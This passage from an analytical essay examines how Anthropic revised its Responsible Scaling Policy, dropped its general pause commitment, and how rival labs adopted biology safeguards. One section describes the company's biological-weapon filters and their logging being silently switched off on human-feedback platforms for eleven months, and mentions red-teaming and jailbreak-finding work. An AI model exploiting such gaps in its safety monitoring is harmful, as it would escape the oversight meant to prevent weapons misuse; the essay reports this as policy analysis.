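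Anthropic changed the definition of this threshold again on 26 May 2026, about two weeks before it released Fable 5. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the new definition covers only models that replace scarce experts and leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. He now expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if it technically has not. He thought Anthropic's release decisions had been good, but wanted companies to honour their thresholds even when that seemed pointless, because otherwise setting them in advance has little value.

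### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic had summed up the older policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI describes the first version as committing the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3 drops the commitment to pause as a general rule.

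Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was preparing for a possible conflict between safety and competition and did not say that ASL-3 had caused one.

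Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too. Neither promise is specifically about biological weapons. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to withdraw Opus 4 if it could not provide ASL-3 protections or an equivalent. Version 3.4 includes a plan to maintain those protections but does not require Anthropic to withdraw a model if it fails to do so.

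People disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions had allowed it to relax key commitments if rivals were not making similar ones. He admitted that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier text on such commitments, which said developers would delay "if needed". The commenter granted that this did not explicitly promise that one company would pause alone, but found it odd to read it as promising a delay only if others delayed too.

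Both sides have a point. Version 2.2 did allow an exception, but a narrow one, and Version 3 makes that exception the normal case. Version 3 is stricter in one respect, because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to risks other companies already create. Neither had to approve the release of Opus 4.

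Anthropic later stressed that it remained free to pause, and in November 2026 it did. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reported on 19 November that the company had activated part of its scaling policy just before its stock market listing. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei described the company's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral, though he still considered a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic had by then removed most of its obligation to hold back models, and the stricter rules of 2025 had never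 required it to hold one back.

### What other developers did

Anthropic's main competitors took comparable steps within about three months of the Opus 4 release.

| Developer | First step | How close to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, July 2025 | Very close: full safeguards without definitive evidence |
| Google DeepMind | First early-warning alert for chemical and biological risk, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Partly: extra mitigations, but little detail on how they worked |
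| xAI | Said by about August 2025 that its best models might have dangerous biological capabilities | Weak: the AI Lab Watch blog found its claims about safeguards dubious |

Other companies added protections after Anthropic did, and Anthropic counted similar filters at some companies as a success of its policy. It did not name those companies or show that they had acted because of its example.

The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI simply imitated Anthropic. ChatGPT Agent came out at most ten weeks after Opus 4. Anthropic had needed at least seven months to prepare its safeguards, so OpenAI had almost certainly begun before it knew what Anthropic would announce. OpenAI had also been running its monitor on o3 and o4-mini since April. If Anthropic's research influenced OpenAI's safeguards, it more likely did so through the January 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers, which described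 the method for anyone to use.

Anthropic's announcement in May may have made OpenAI and Google more willing to admit, by August, that their models might be dangerous. Once Anthropic had done so, the admission was less likely to frighten customers and harder to avoid. But the two companies were also releasing stronger models than in the spring, and better test results could have led them to the same admission. If a company reclassified a model it had already released, such as o3, that would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence, because no new capability could explain the decision.

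xAI's change was larger in one respect, because in June it had still not disclosed whether it tested its models for biological risk. Yet a company that moves from silence to doubtful claims in a couple of months may have learned mainly that it was expected to say something.

There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced its rivals earlier, through the policy itself. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its publication in 2023. Each framework set a threshold that called for a response once the company's models improved enough. On this account, Anthropic helped cause the activations of summer 2025 mostly through the policy it had published two years earlier.

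Amodei describes one way such influence might work. When recruits join because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible and would leave little public trace, but Amodei has more reason than anyone to believe it, and he does not give the biology filters as an example.

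Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would not only lead to imitation but also persuade governments and other companies to act together. It admits that such joint action mostly did not happen.

### How the later record fits the three explanations

After attention to the activation faded, Anthropic kept working on the filters and extended them to the Sonnet line, where they made up a larger share of running costs. This suggests that the activation was not mainly marketing. Anthropic also completed its automated system for finding jailbreaks, one of its public goals, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

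The main evidence on the other side is that the biological filters did not run on the human feedback platforms for eleven months. The Next Web reported that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could have noticed the problem from the usual records. Many of the outside firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. When Anthropic searched the old conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from its own staff and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62 others.

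This neglect was serious, but carelessness in a growing company explains it better than indifference does. A company concerned only with appearances would also be careless where customers and journalists could not see, but Anthropic found the problem and published it despite the embarrassment. According to the Webull report, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as low in August, up from "very low but not negligible" in February. A company trying to protect its image would have had little reason to publish a worse rating.

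The explanation that Opus 4 was an easy call fits the record best where precaution would have been difficult. Anthropic acted on doubt about CBRN-3, for which it had safeguards, and about AI R&D-4, for which it could write a report. It was readier to dismiss its doubts about CBRN-4, for which it had nothing prepared, and then rewrote the policy so that its own plans would be "difficult but still achievable". This suggests that the rule "if in doubt, protect" had a practical limit, though it does not show that Anthropic was insincere about Opus 4. Nobody could have seen that limit in May 2025, because the safeguards were ready.

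Some later decisions were harder. Blocking almost all biology on Fable 5 annoyed customers Anthropic was trying to attract, and pausing releases costs a company much more than adding a filter. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a real loss. However, both concerned far more capable models, and the blocking also let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 sooner.

If Anthropic activated the protections out of caution, it should adjust them as the evidence changes. It has strengthened them as its models improved, which fits this explanation. Nobody has seen it relax them, even for Opus 4, which was the best opportunity because Anthropic had raised the possibility. The safeguards had been running for almost a year by the time Mythos Preview probably crossed the threshold. This is the strongest support in the later record for starting early, whether or not Opus 4 needed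 them.
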